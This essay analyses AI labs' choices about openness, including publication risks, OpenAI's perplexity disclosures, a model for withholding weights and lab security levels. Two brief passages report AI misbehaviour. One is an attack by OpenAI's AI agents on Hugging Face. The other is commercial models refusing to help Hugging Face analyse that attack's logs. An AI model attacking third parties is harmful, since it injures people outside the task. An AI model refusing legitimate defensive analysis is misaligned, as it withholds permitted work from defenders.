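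Paris and Rismani write about people who use a model, but their argument also applies to people who oversee a lab. A report that a model can help someone make a weapon has an effect only if someone can both understand it and has the authority to act on it. An academic may understand the report but lack that authority, and a regulator who has it may lack the technical staff to understand the report. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often openness fails for these reasons.

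Authorities can sometimes do what an ordinary reader of a safety report can't, because a state can use a lawsuit to demand documents and seek a court order. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI on the unproven allegation that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, the attorney general's evidence included the July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

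Legal liability can also make a disclosure more believable. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already reported a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

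Disclosure is not enough for accountability, as the system-safety objection shows, but it can still be useful before anyone has the power to act. Governments often regulate an industry only after learning that its products cause harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that asbestos and oil companies found evidence of harm early and kept it private, which delayed action for decades. If the companies had published it, regulators might have gained the authority to act much sooner.

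### Coordination between rivals

A lab that slows down for safety reasons may fall behind its competitors. It has more reason to slow down if they accept the same limit and it can check whether they keep to it. Checking requires a common measure of progress and labs willing to publish their scores.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It also published its models' scores, which labs usually treat as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text.

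To calculate the score, a lab runs the model on text that it kept out of the training data. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the text has *N* tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at step *i*, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N).

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, as is usual for this kind of score.

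| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.48 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Possible future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | unknown |

On this assumption, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Recent models give it at least 45%. The improvement seems small compared with the change in what the models can do. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

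He thinks better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, and that AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He doubts that safety research would keep up. He therefore proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

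OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Publishing scores probably helps competitors less than publishing a training method would, because a rival that sees the scores learns how far ahead or behind it is but still has to work out how to match them.

### Problems with perplexity as a common measure

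OpenAI tested its models on its own internal code. Other labs can't repeat the test without access to that code, and their scores on other text wouldn't be comparable. Even on the same test, a model may do better just because it trained on similar material. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models' scores on standard benchmarks closely follow how well the words in their training data match those in the test. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out that a single test set usually mixes many kinds of language, and they built a benchmark that covers 546 of them separately. Labs could publish scores for many kinds of text, but that would make it harder to agree on one limit.

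Labs also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 12-byte passage, with a total loss of 3 (the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities). One tokenizer divides the passage into three tokens and the other into four. Log-perplexity is the loss per token, so it is 3/3 = 1.0 for the first model and 3/4 = 0.75 for the second, although they predicted the text equally well.

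Dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes solves this problem. Both models in the example then score about 0.36 bits per byte. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes software that does this for models with different tokenizers. OpenAI's own figures may need a similar correction, because Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they don't account for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

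A more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't reflect what a lab does after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although the models are almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki's proposal to include other measurements could fix this, but he didn't say which ones.

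It is also unclear how much of the gain in ability comes from better prediction. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models have been improving in many ways at once, so a jump in mathematical ability at a lower perplexity doesn't show that better prediction caused the jump. No one knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach either, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would have to be very precise.

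### How other labs responded

Microsoft soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it described as roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, which let it use the same test data. But Microsoft is not a typical rival, as it owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner, and has a licence to its models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

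Anthropic would be a better test. Mowshowitz called on it to publish its scores, but noted that it had just sold shares to the public and that securities law might make that difficult until at least 14 December. Its legal duties to investors can therefore both make its disclosures more credible and delay them. Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin's argument that the scores can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI is willing to publish them. If he is right, each lab that discloses its scores makes it harder for the others to refuse.

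Competition for staff may also spread good practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This only works for practices that candidates can see. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Amodei's claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

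Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated the call for shared limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI's disclosure gave other labs a starting point for negotiation, but without answers to those questions, a lab that slowed down would still have to trust its rivals to do the same.

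### Whether openness disperses power

Supporters often argue that open weights prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer raises its prices, changes its rules or goes out of business.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that researchers in the Global South use unmodified AI models at least as much as the average across groups of countries. But the share of these researchers' AI-related papers that relied on models available only through a company's service rose from 0.4% to 10.0%, the highest of any group. That share was lowest in China, where public funding is most common. They conclude that research systems now differ more in how much control they have over AI than in whether they use it.

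But as Marwala noted, many people lack the computing infrastructure to run such a model. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. If Microsoft gave away the weights of a model that size, governments and other large companies would benefit most. Many more people can run smaller models, but those are less capable.

This makes the dispute partly about which kind of power matters. A government that no longer depends on a foreign company gains something important, even if most of its citizens could never run the model. A small research group may need computing power as well as weights. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data, researchers who received hardware or time on public supercomputers were more likely to extend models and to use open-weight ones, while those who received cloud credits from companies were less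 likely to use open-weight models. The researchers chose which resources to apply for, so the type of support may not have caused the difference.

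## How publication can increase risk

The disclosures that let outsiders check a lab's claims and build on its research can also do harm. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Publishing AI research can create such hazards in three ways.

The most obvious risk is direct misuse, where someone reads about a flaw or a method and uses it to hurt people. Publication can also spread capabilities faster, because other developers, some with weak safeguards, can copy a training method and reach a dangerous ability sooner. Finally, it can reduce the leading developer's lead, which leaves less time for safety work before a rival catches up.

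A publication can increase risk by enabling direct misuse or by speeding up the race between labs, and some publications do only one of these. A cheaper way to train models would not help a burglar or a poisoner, but it could save a rival lab several months. Instructions for making a virus more contagious could help someone cause an outbreak, but they would not affect the race. A lab that checks its papers only for direct misuse will therefore miss much of the risk.

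### Bostrom's argument about races

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) gave the most systematic early account of the race problem. At the time, the leading companies still presented most of their research openly. Bostrom examined the effects of greater openness, both in the near term and when developers approach AI that equals or surpasses humans.

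He favoured almost any kind of openness in the near term, because software and ideas cost very little to copy and releasing them lets more people benefit. The effect is less clear over a period long enough for new research, because companies that can't profit from their ideas may invest less in developing them. His best guess was that a lab choosing to be more open would still speed up progress somewhat, and that faster progress would do more good than harm.

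Bostrom viewed the long term differently. Developers of very advanced AI would have to make it do what they intend, and society would have to ensure that the people who control it use it for the common good. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for either, but Bostrom thought openness would change the speed only modestly. He was more worried that openness would make the race between developers closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front.

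Publication helps stragglers most, and a simple model in one of Bostrom's footnotes shows why and how large the effect could be. Suppose that building the system requires five key ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one of them in a given period. A team of ten then has a 1 − 0.9^10 chance, or about 65%. If each must find all five ideas without help, the team is more than 11,000 times as likely to succeed, because its advantage multiplies with every idea. If four of the five have already been published, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. The numbers are invented, and Bostrom considered the model too simple to be realistic.

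A close race is dangerous because the leader can't pause without losing the lead. Bostrom imagined a system that needs six months of further safety work after the rest is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken, possibly by a less careful one. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system is slower or less capable than the unsafe one. With enough competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

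Closer competition also makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI, which was one of OpenAI's founding reasons for openness. Bostrom accepted that this was attractive, but he thought many independent developers would find it harder to agree on limits, and on balance he expected a closer race to raise the risk of a permanent catastrophe. He also recognised that this judgement depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those now alive have a stronger reason to want advanced AI soon.

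His conclusions differ by what a lab discloses:

| Type of disclosure | Near term | As AI approaches or passes human level |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Beneficial | Probably harmful, because the leader's margin shrinks |
| Safety techniques | Beneficial | Beneficial, unless they reveal much about how to build the system |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Beneficial | Mixed, because society can prepare but rivals may race harder |
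| Goals and governance | Beneficial | Beneficial, because rivals have more reason to trust the lab |

### Safety techniques, capabilities and trust

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. A published technique makes safety easier for every developer, including whichever one finishes first. Outsiders may also improve safety work more than they improve capabilities. A lab soon notices if its model is less capable than it hoped, but it can mistakenly believe for a long time that the model is safe, so it benefits more from outside judgement about safety.

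Openness about capabilities means telling people what a lab's systems can do and what it expects them to do next, without explaining how. OpenAI did this when it released its pretraining scores. Governments need this information to plan, but it also shows rivals how close they are to the lab. Bostrom cites a model in which that knowledge makes a safe outcome less likely on average, even if it doesn't help anyone build anything. This could happen because a lab that learns it is only just behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

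Secrecy can intensify a race too, because a developer that doesn't know what a rival intends may assume the worst and hurry. Bostrom argued that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits of AI even when somebody else builds it first. He suggested that they hold shares in one another, run joint projects, or let a trusted third party monitor everyone's progress.

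This objection is strong against secrecy about goals and plans, but I think it is a much weaker argument for publishing methods. A lab learns very little from a rival's algorithm about how the rival would use its power. Bostrom did think that a habit of publishing could serve as a promise to share, but only if a lab couldn't easily abandon it. He considered a policy of openness while advanced AI is distant and secrecy later, since early findings would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But he pointed out that a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't credibly promised anything. OpenAI's history fits that description quite well.

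### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Direct misuse is a separate problem from the race, because the same finding can help both those who would exploit it and those who would stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) describes the factors that determine which side gains more.

How much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, but also on whether they have the skill and resources to use it. Defenders need skill and resources too, but publication must also attract people who will look for a solution, a solution must exist, and somebody must get it to everyone at risk. If any of these is missing, defenders can understand the danger and still be unable to do anything about it.

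These factors usually favor publishing software flaws. Attackers often find the flaws independently, so keeping them secret gives limited protection. The vendor can normally write a patch and send it to millions of machines, and attackers can't use the published flaw against anyone who has installed the patch.

Biological methods are very different because the weakness is in the human body, which no vendor can patch. A vaccine may take years to develop, if one is possible, and then billions of people have to receive it, while an attacker needs only one working pathogen. Publication may also give attackers what is hardest for them to get, a method that few people could have worked out alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that unwritten laboratory skill has long been one of the main protections against misuse, and worry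 that AI systems connected to automated laboratories could remove it. They conclude that the balance may not favour openness for biological risks. Biologists have restrained themselves before, notably at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and in the dispute over avian flu experiments that began in 2011.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publication often favours defence, and could not assume the same of AI. Some AI findings resemble software flaws. A developer that learns of a way to bypass the safeguards on its hosted model can quickly change the model. But a better way to deceive people with generated text exploits a weakness in readers, which a software update cannot fix.

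### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a disclosure is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) credits Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that open models need to be assessed this way, since a model's risk depends on the available substitutes. If everyone can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk, however dangerous both are.

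The marginal risk of publishing a finding is harder to judge when part of it is already public. Suppose an attack on a type of computer network has two steps. The first is public, and a lab has just discovered the second. Fifty criminal groups could carry out the attack if they had complete instructions, and 30 of them have specialists who would work out the second step within a year. Publishing it would make the attack possible for the other 20 groups and let the 30 attack up to a year sooner.

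The marginal risk of publication depends on how hard the missing part of a method is to find, not on how much of the method is already public. The lab's paper isn't responsible for all 50 groups, but its share can't be calculated from the fact that half the method was already public. If the second step were too hard for any group to find, the public half would be useless and publication would add all 50.

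This reasoning has two weaknesses even when the estimates are right. First, small effects add up. If five papers each enable ten more groups, every author can truthfully say that their paper made little difference, although together the papers enabled 50. Second, it lets researchers justify publishing a finding because someone else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not count this in favour of publishing. If everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes, though they could all have agreed not to. The chance that attackers will discover the finding themselves does count, because scientists cannot prevent that by agreeing not to publish.

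Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. Tomašev and colleagues report that general-purpose language models add only marginally to the biological risk already posed by internet searches, but they base this on studies from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved so much since then that I would not rely on that finding for a release decision now.

### When to disclose a flaw

A lab that has found a flaw can also choose when to disclose it and to whom, and these choices can matter a lot.

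Suppose a lab finds a flaw in widely used software. If the lab publishes at once, attackers can use the flaw from month 1, and the vendor patches it by month 4. If the lab stays silent, attackers discover the flaw in month 6, and the vendor learns of it only from the attacks and patches it by month 11. The lab can also warn the vendor privately and publish in month 4, when the patch is ready.

Now remove the patch, and count the months in which attackers can use the flaw during the first two years.

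| Lab's choice | Months of exposure with a patch | Months of exposure in two years without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 3 | 23 |
| Stay silent | 5 | 18 |
| Warn defenders privately, then publish in month 4 | 0 | 20 |

Silence is the worst choice if a patch is possible but the best if it isn't, because publication then only lets attackers begin sooner. Warning defenders privately before publishing also loses its advantage, since the danger no longer ends in month 4. The lab could still warn defenders and never publish, which would give them the same 18 months as silence but let them use that time to prepare to limit the damage.

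The result also depends on attackers finding the flaw in month 6. If finding it took them ten years, the software might be out of use by then, and silence would be better than immediate publication, even with a patch.

The zero in the table is optimistic because it assumes that nobody leaks the warning and that everyone installs the patch in month 4. Patches can also reveal the flaws they fix. Open-source developers often publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. They did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The safe interval between publishing a fix and delivering it is therefore much shorter than it was when attackers had to study the code by hand.

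### A model of withholding weights

Releasing a model's weights raises the same question about timing, with more groups involved. Commey's paper models the choice for a lab that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. The lab can keep the model under its control, publish the weights at once, or publish them later after giving selected defenders early access. If it publishes, it can include safeguards or omit almost all of them.

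Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get a substitute by stealing one, using a foreign release or developing their own. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software.

The central variables are the rates at which sophisticated attackers (λ_S) and defenders (λ_D) find an adequate substitute while the lab withholds its model. Each group waits 1/λ on average. In the baseline, λ_S is 0.95 a year and λ_D is 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43.

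The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Immediate release would have given the group the capability for certain, so this is also the amount by which release raises its chance of having the capability at that date. After one year the figures are:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the lab withholds | Increase from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
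| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | close to 100 percentage points |

Withholding a model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. This doesn't mean the lab should release the model, because opportunistic attackers gain the most from release. The advantage that release gives defenders can also disappear if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

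To compare the policies, Commey adds up their benefits and harms over time:

*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the benefit from access, such as privacy and local control, and *H* is the expected harm, including harm from opportunistic misuse. Harm rises more than proportionally as the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities widens in attackers' favor. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later effects, and *I* is the one-time, irreversible loss that results because the lab can't recall weights that people have copied.

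With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing them immediately with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent control. Publishing them with minimal restrictions is clearly the worst. Commey doesn't recommend that specific delay, partly because the calculation capped the delay at two years.

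Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of values Commey allowed, so they aren't probabilities that each policy is right. Permanent control was best 7.7% of the time with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe.

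### What the model leaves out

The model's inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. The most important one may be the benefit from access, which Commey sets higher for open weights than for controlled access in every case. Varying that difference moved permanent control's share from 31.5% to 6.5%, a larger change than resulted from varying how fast attackers find substitutes. The model's support for release is therefore much less convincing to a reader who doubts that open weights bring large benefits.

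Commey also assumes that the lab keeps to its announced policy, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. The last assumption is doubtful because the most likely substitute is another company's open-weight model, which becomes available to everyone on the same day. A shared substitute would shrink the difference between attackers and defenders, but it wouldn't reverse the main result if attackers also have faster routes of their own. Commey's model also takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input, so it can't settle disagreements about how likely one is.

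Restrictions on AI models have hindered defenders in at least one case. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own systems. This case does not show how common the problem is, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted open-weight model in reserve.

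### How much delay withholding can buy

A leading lab that keeps its weights private gains a delay of, at most, roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the lab's own restrictions no longer keep the ability from people who can run it.

The most careful estimates concern cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that these models are four to seven months behind. AISI gave models 70 short tasks requiring particular skills. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers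 the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Its internal tests had found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

Estimates from other sources are similar:

| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months on average |
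| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities | 3 months on average |

The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied in full to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the real gap would be close to eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months for general capabilities, based on outside data.

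The delay also varies with the task and the period. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but remained far behind the best American models at offensive cyber tasks. In earlier years, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The average delay after past releases is therefore a poor guide to how quickly others will reproduce an unusually large advance, as AISI points out about the jump in cyber abilities it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

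Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so most small criminal groups and small defenders can't run it. Other models are very cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

A delay of four to seven months is useful only if defenders can act within it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders have protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public:

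μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place and τ is the length of the delay in years. In the baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. If a rival's open-weight release ends the delay after four months, defenders have about a 50% chance of being ready in time, and after seven months the chance is 63%. If defenders take two years on average, as they might with a new vaccine, the chance falls to between 13% and 20%. Withholding weights can therefore give software companies time to fix many flaws, but the delay will rarely be long enough to prepare for a biological threat.

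These estimates cover a period in which the leading labs already keep their weights and most of their methods private. They don't show how much faster others would catch up if the labs published everything, or how much slower if every developer withheld its weights. Any one frontier developer could also end the estimated delay by releasing its own model. Even a six-month delay has some value while a lab is still finding out what its model can do, because the lab can't take the weights back after publishing them.

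## Guarding secrets while letting staff share information

A lab can gain four to seven months by withholding a model's weights, but it loses that advantage as soon as somebody steals them. Labs therefore guard what they don't publish, mostly by limiting who can see it. These limits also keep information from employees, some of whom would have noticed a mistake or objected to a plan.

### What a lab protects and from whom

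Weights are the most obvious target because a thief can use them at once. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that access to weights lets people remove most of a model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could then distribute the unrestricted version widely. Training methods are valuable to a rival that can afford to train its own models. Labs also hold customer data, such as the documents people send to a chatbot, and a theft could hurt the customers more than the lab. Unreleased results show what the next model can do and when to expect it, which competitors and investors would like to know.

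Outside intruders range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. A rival company can hire away staff or train its own model on the answers of a lab's model, which is called distillation. Insiders already have access and may misuse it for money, under threat or out of conviction. They can also reveal secrets by accident.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways to steal a lab's methods. The 20 experts consulted for it worried most about people, including employees who take bribes, recruits planted by an adversary, and researchers who say too much at a conference. They rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, such as those that use exposed passwords or badly configured systems, which take little skill to exploit once found.

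### Why weights and ideas need different protection

A lab can confine weights because they are very large files that only certain machines need. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose keeping the weights of the most capable models in isolated "enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. They intend the limit to prevent theft even if the other defences fail.

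A model the size of Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has at least 2.8 terabytes of weights. If an enclave limited outgoing data to a hypothetical 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who took over the whole connection would need about 324 days to copy them. A 1,600-word description of a training method takes up about 10 kilobytes, so the intruder could copy it in a tenth of a second, and a researcher could remember the method without copying anything.

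Methods are hard to confine because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer but compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result, and one successful theft could remove much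 of that disadvantage.

### Security by obscurity

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Only the key has to stay secret, and its owner can change it. Security engineers now apply the idea to computer systems in general, and they criticize reliance on hiding how a system works as "security by obscurity."

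*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), a paper on AI, accepts that secrecy can make an attack harder when it is one defence among several. It argues that making secrecy the main defence is dangerous, because it gives the designers false confidence and keeps away outsiders who might have found the flaws.

For an AI lab, the principle applies best to the protections themselves. A lab should be able to reveal how it encrypts weights and controls access without making theft much easier. A filter is weak if it stops dangerous requests only because attackers don't know its rules, since they can keep trying requests until one gets through.

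Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't imply that a lab should publish its weights, training methods or customer data. The security system protects these, as a cipher protects the message in a letter. A lab may have good reasons to publish a method, but keeping it secret doesn't violate the principle.

Some AI secrets are harder to classify. Security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, but an AI model's behaviour comes from its training data, so outsiders can't fully examine the model without that data. It is also hard to decide whether to publish performance measures. If a lab publishes its test for dangerous behaviour, others can find mistakes in it, but developers may then train models to pass the test without making them safer. The *Pitfalls* paper reports finding no good parallel to this in security research.

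The paper also calls the choice between transparency and innovation false, because the security industry became more open without collapsing. This only partly reassures me, since a company that publishes its encryption method can still sell a product that uses it, but a lab that publishes its best training method may lose much of its lead.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, proposed a scale for measuring a lab's defences. Each of the scale's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to the strongest kind of attack the defences would probably stop.

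| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
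| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The figures for SL3 describe outside groups, whereas an insider has far less money and expertise but starts with access. The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others, since it requires only a plausible claim that the defences would stop most attacks at that level.

SL2 already requires a lab to keep weights on servers and off laptops. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though this was becoming less common.

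Labs refer to the levels in their safety policies but leave themselves considerable flexibility. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 policy, says the policy raised the standard for models open to dangerous misuse to "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches the security of similar models, so no lab would have to improve if every lab relied on such a clause.

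The research organisation GovAI reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has made the SL4 security level a recommendation for the whole industry, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July still begins with recommendations for the industry.

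SL5 remains a plan. Thiergart and colleagues, whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, want labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft focuses on buildings, hardware and staff vetting, which take years to prepare.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five parallel levels for protecting methods, which add to the protections for weights. A lab can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

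### Need-to-know access step by step

Under need-to-know access, staff see only the information their task requires. METR, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies, has published an unusually detailed account, accurate as of February 2026, of how it restricts access in this way.

One organisation that tests AI models starts by assigning information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The names of documents and chat channels begin with the level, so nobody has to remember it. Most staff can see the organisation's own testing methods, and it eventually publishes much of that work. It applies the strictest rules to information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when they will be tested and which company made them.

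When a company provides an unreleased model, staff give it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". They use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can send it requests and read its answers. They also work in a private copy of the testing code that other colleagues can't open.

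New employees then have a one-to-one training session in which someone asks them sensitive questions. If employees tell friends when they lack access to a certain model but decline to comment when they have it, declining amounts to a yes. The policy therefore includes a warning that confirming a lack of access also reveals information, along with warnings about calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays, rooms with poor soundproofing, and forecasts on public prediction markets. Staff should also avoid remarks such as "no lab has anything close to this", which could reveal what they have seen elsewhere.

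Mistakes still happen, so METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses. Staff can report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and the organisation recognises people who handle secrets carefully. This seems sensible, because employees who expected punishment would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

Publishing these rules does little to weaken them, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. Knowing that a codename is an animal doesn't tell an outsider which model it refers to. But METR doesn't report how many slips it has had, so readers can't judge how well the system works. A frontier developer has a harder task than METR, because its teams build one product together and often need each other's results.

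### Need-to-know access inside a lab

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary lab that has found a cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on a different team, needs to know how the method depends on the data.

When a researcher asks about another team's method in a lab with no restrictions, a colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends only a summary of how different data affect the result. At level 3, each team's work has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged information.

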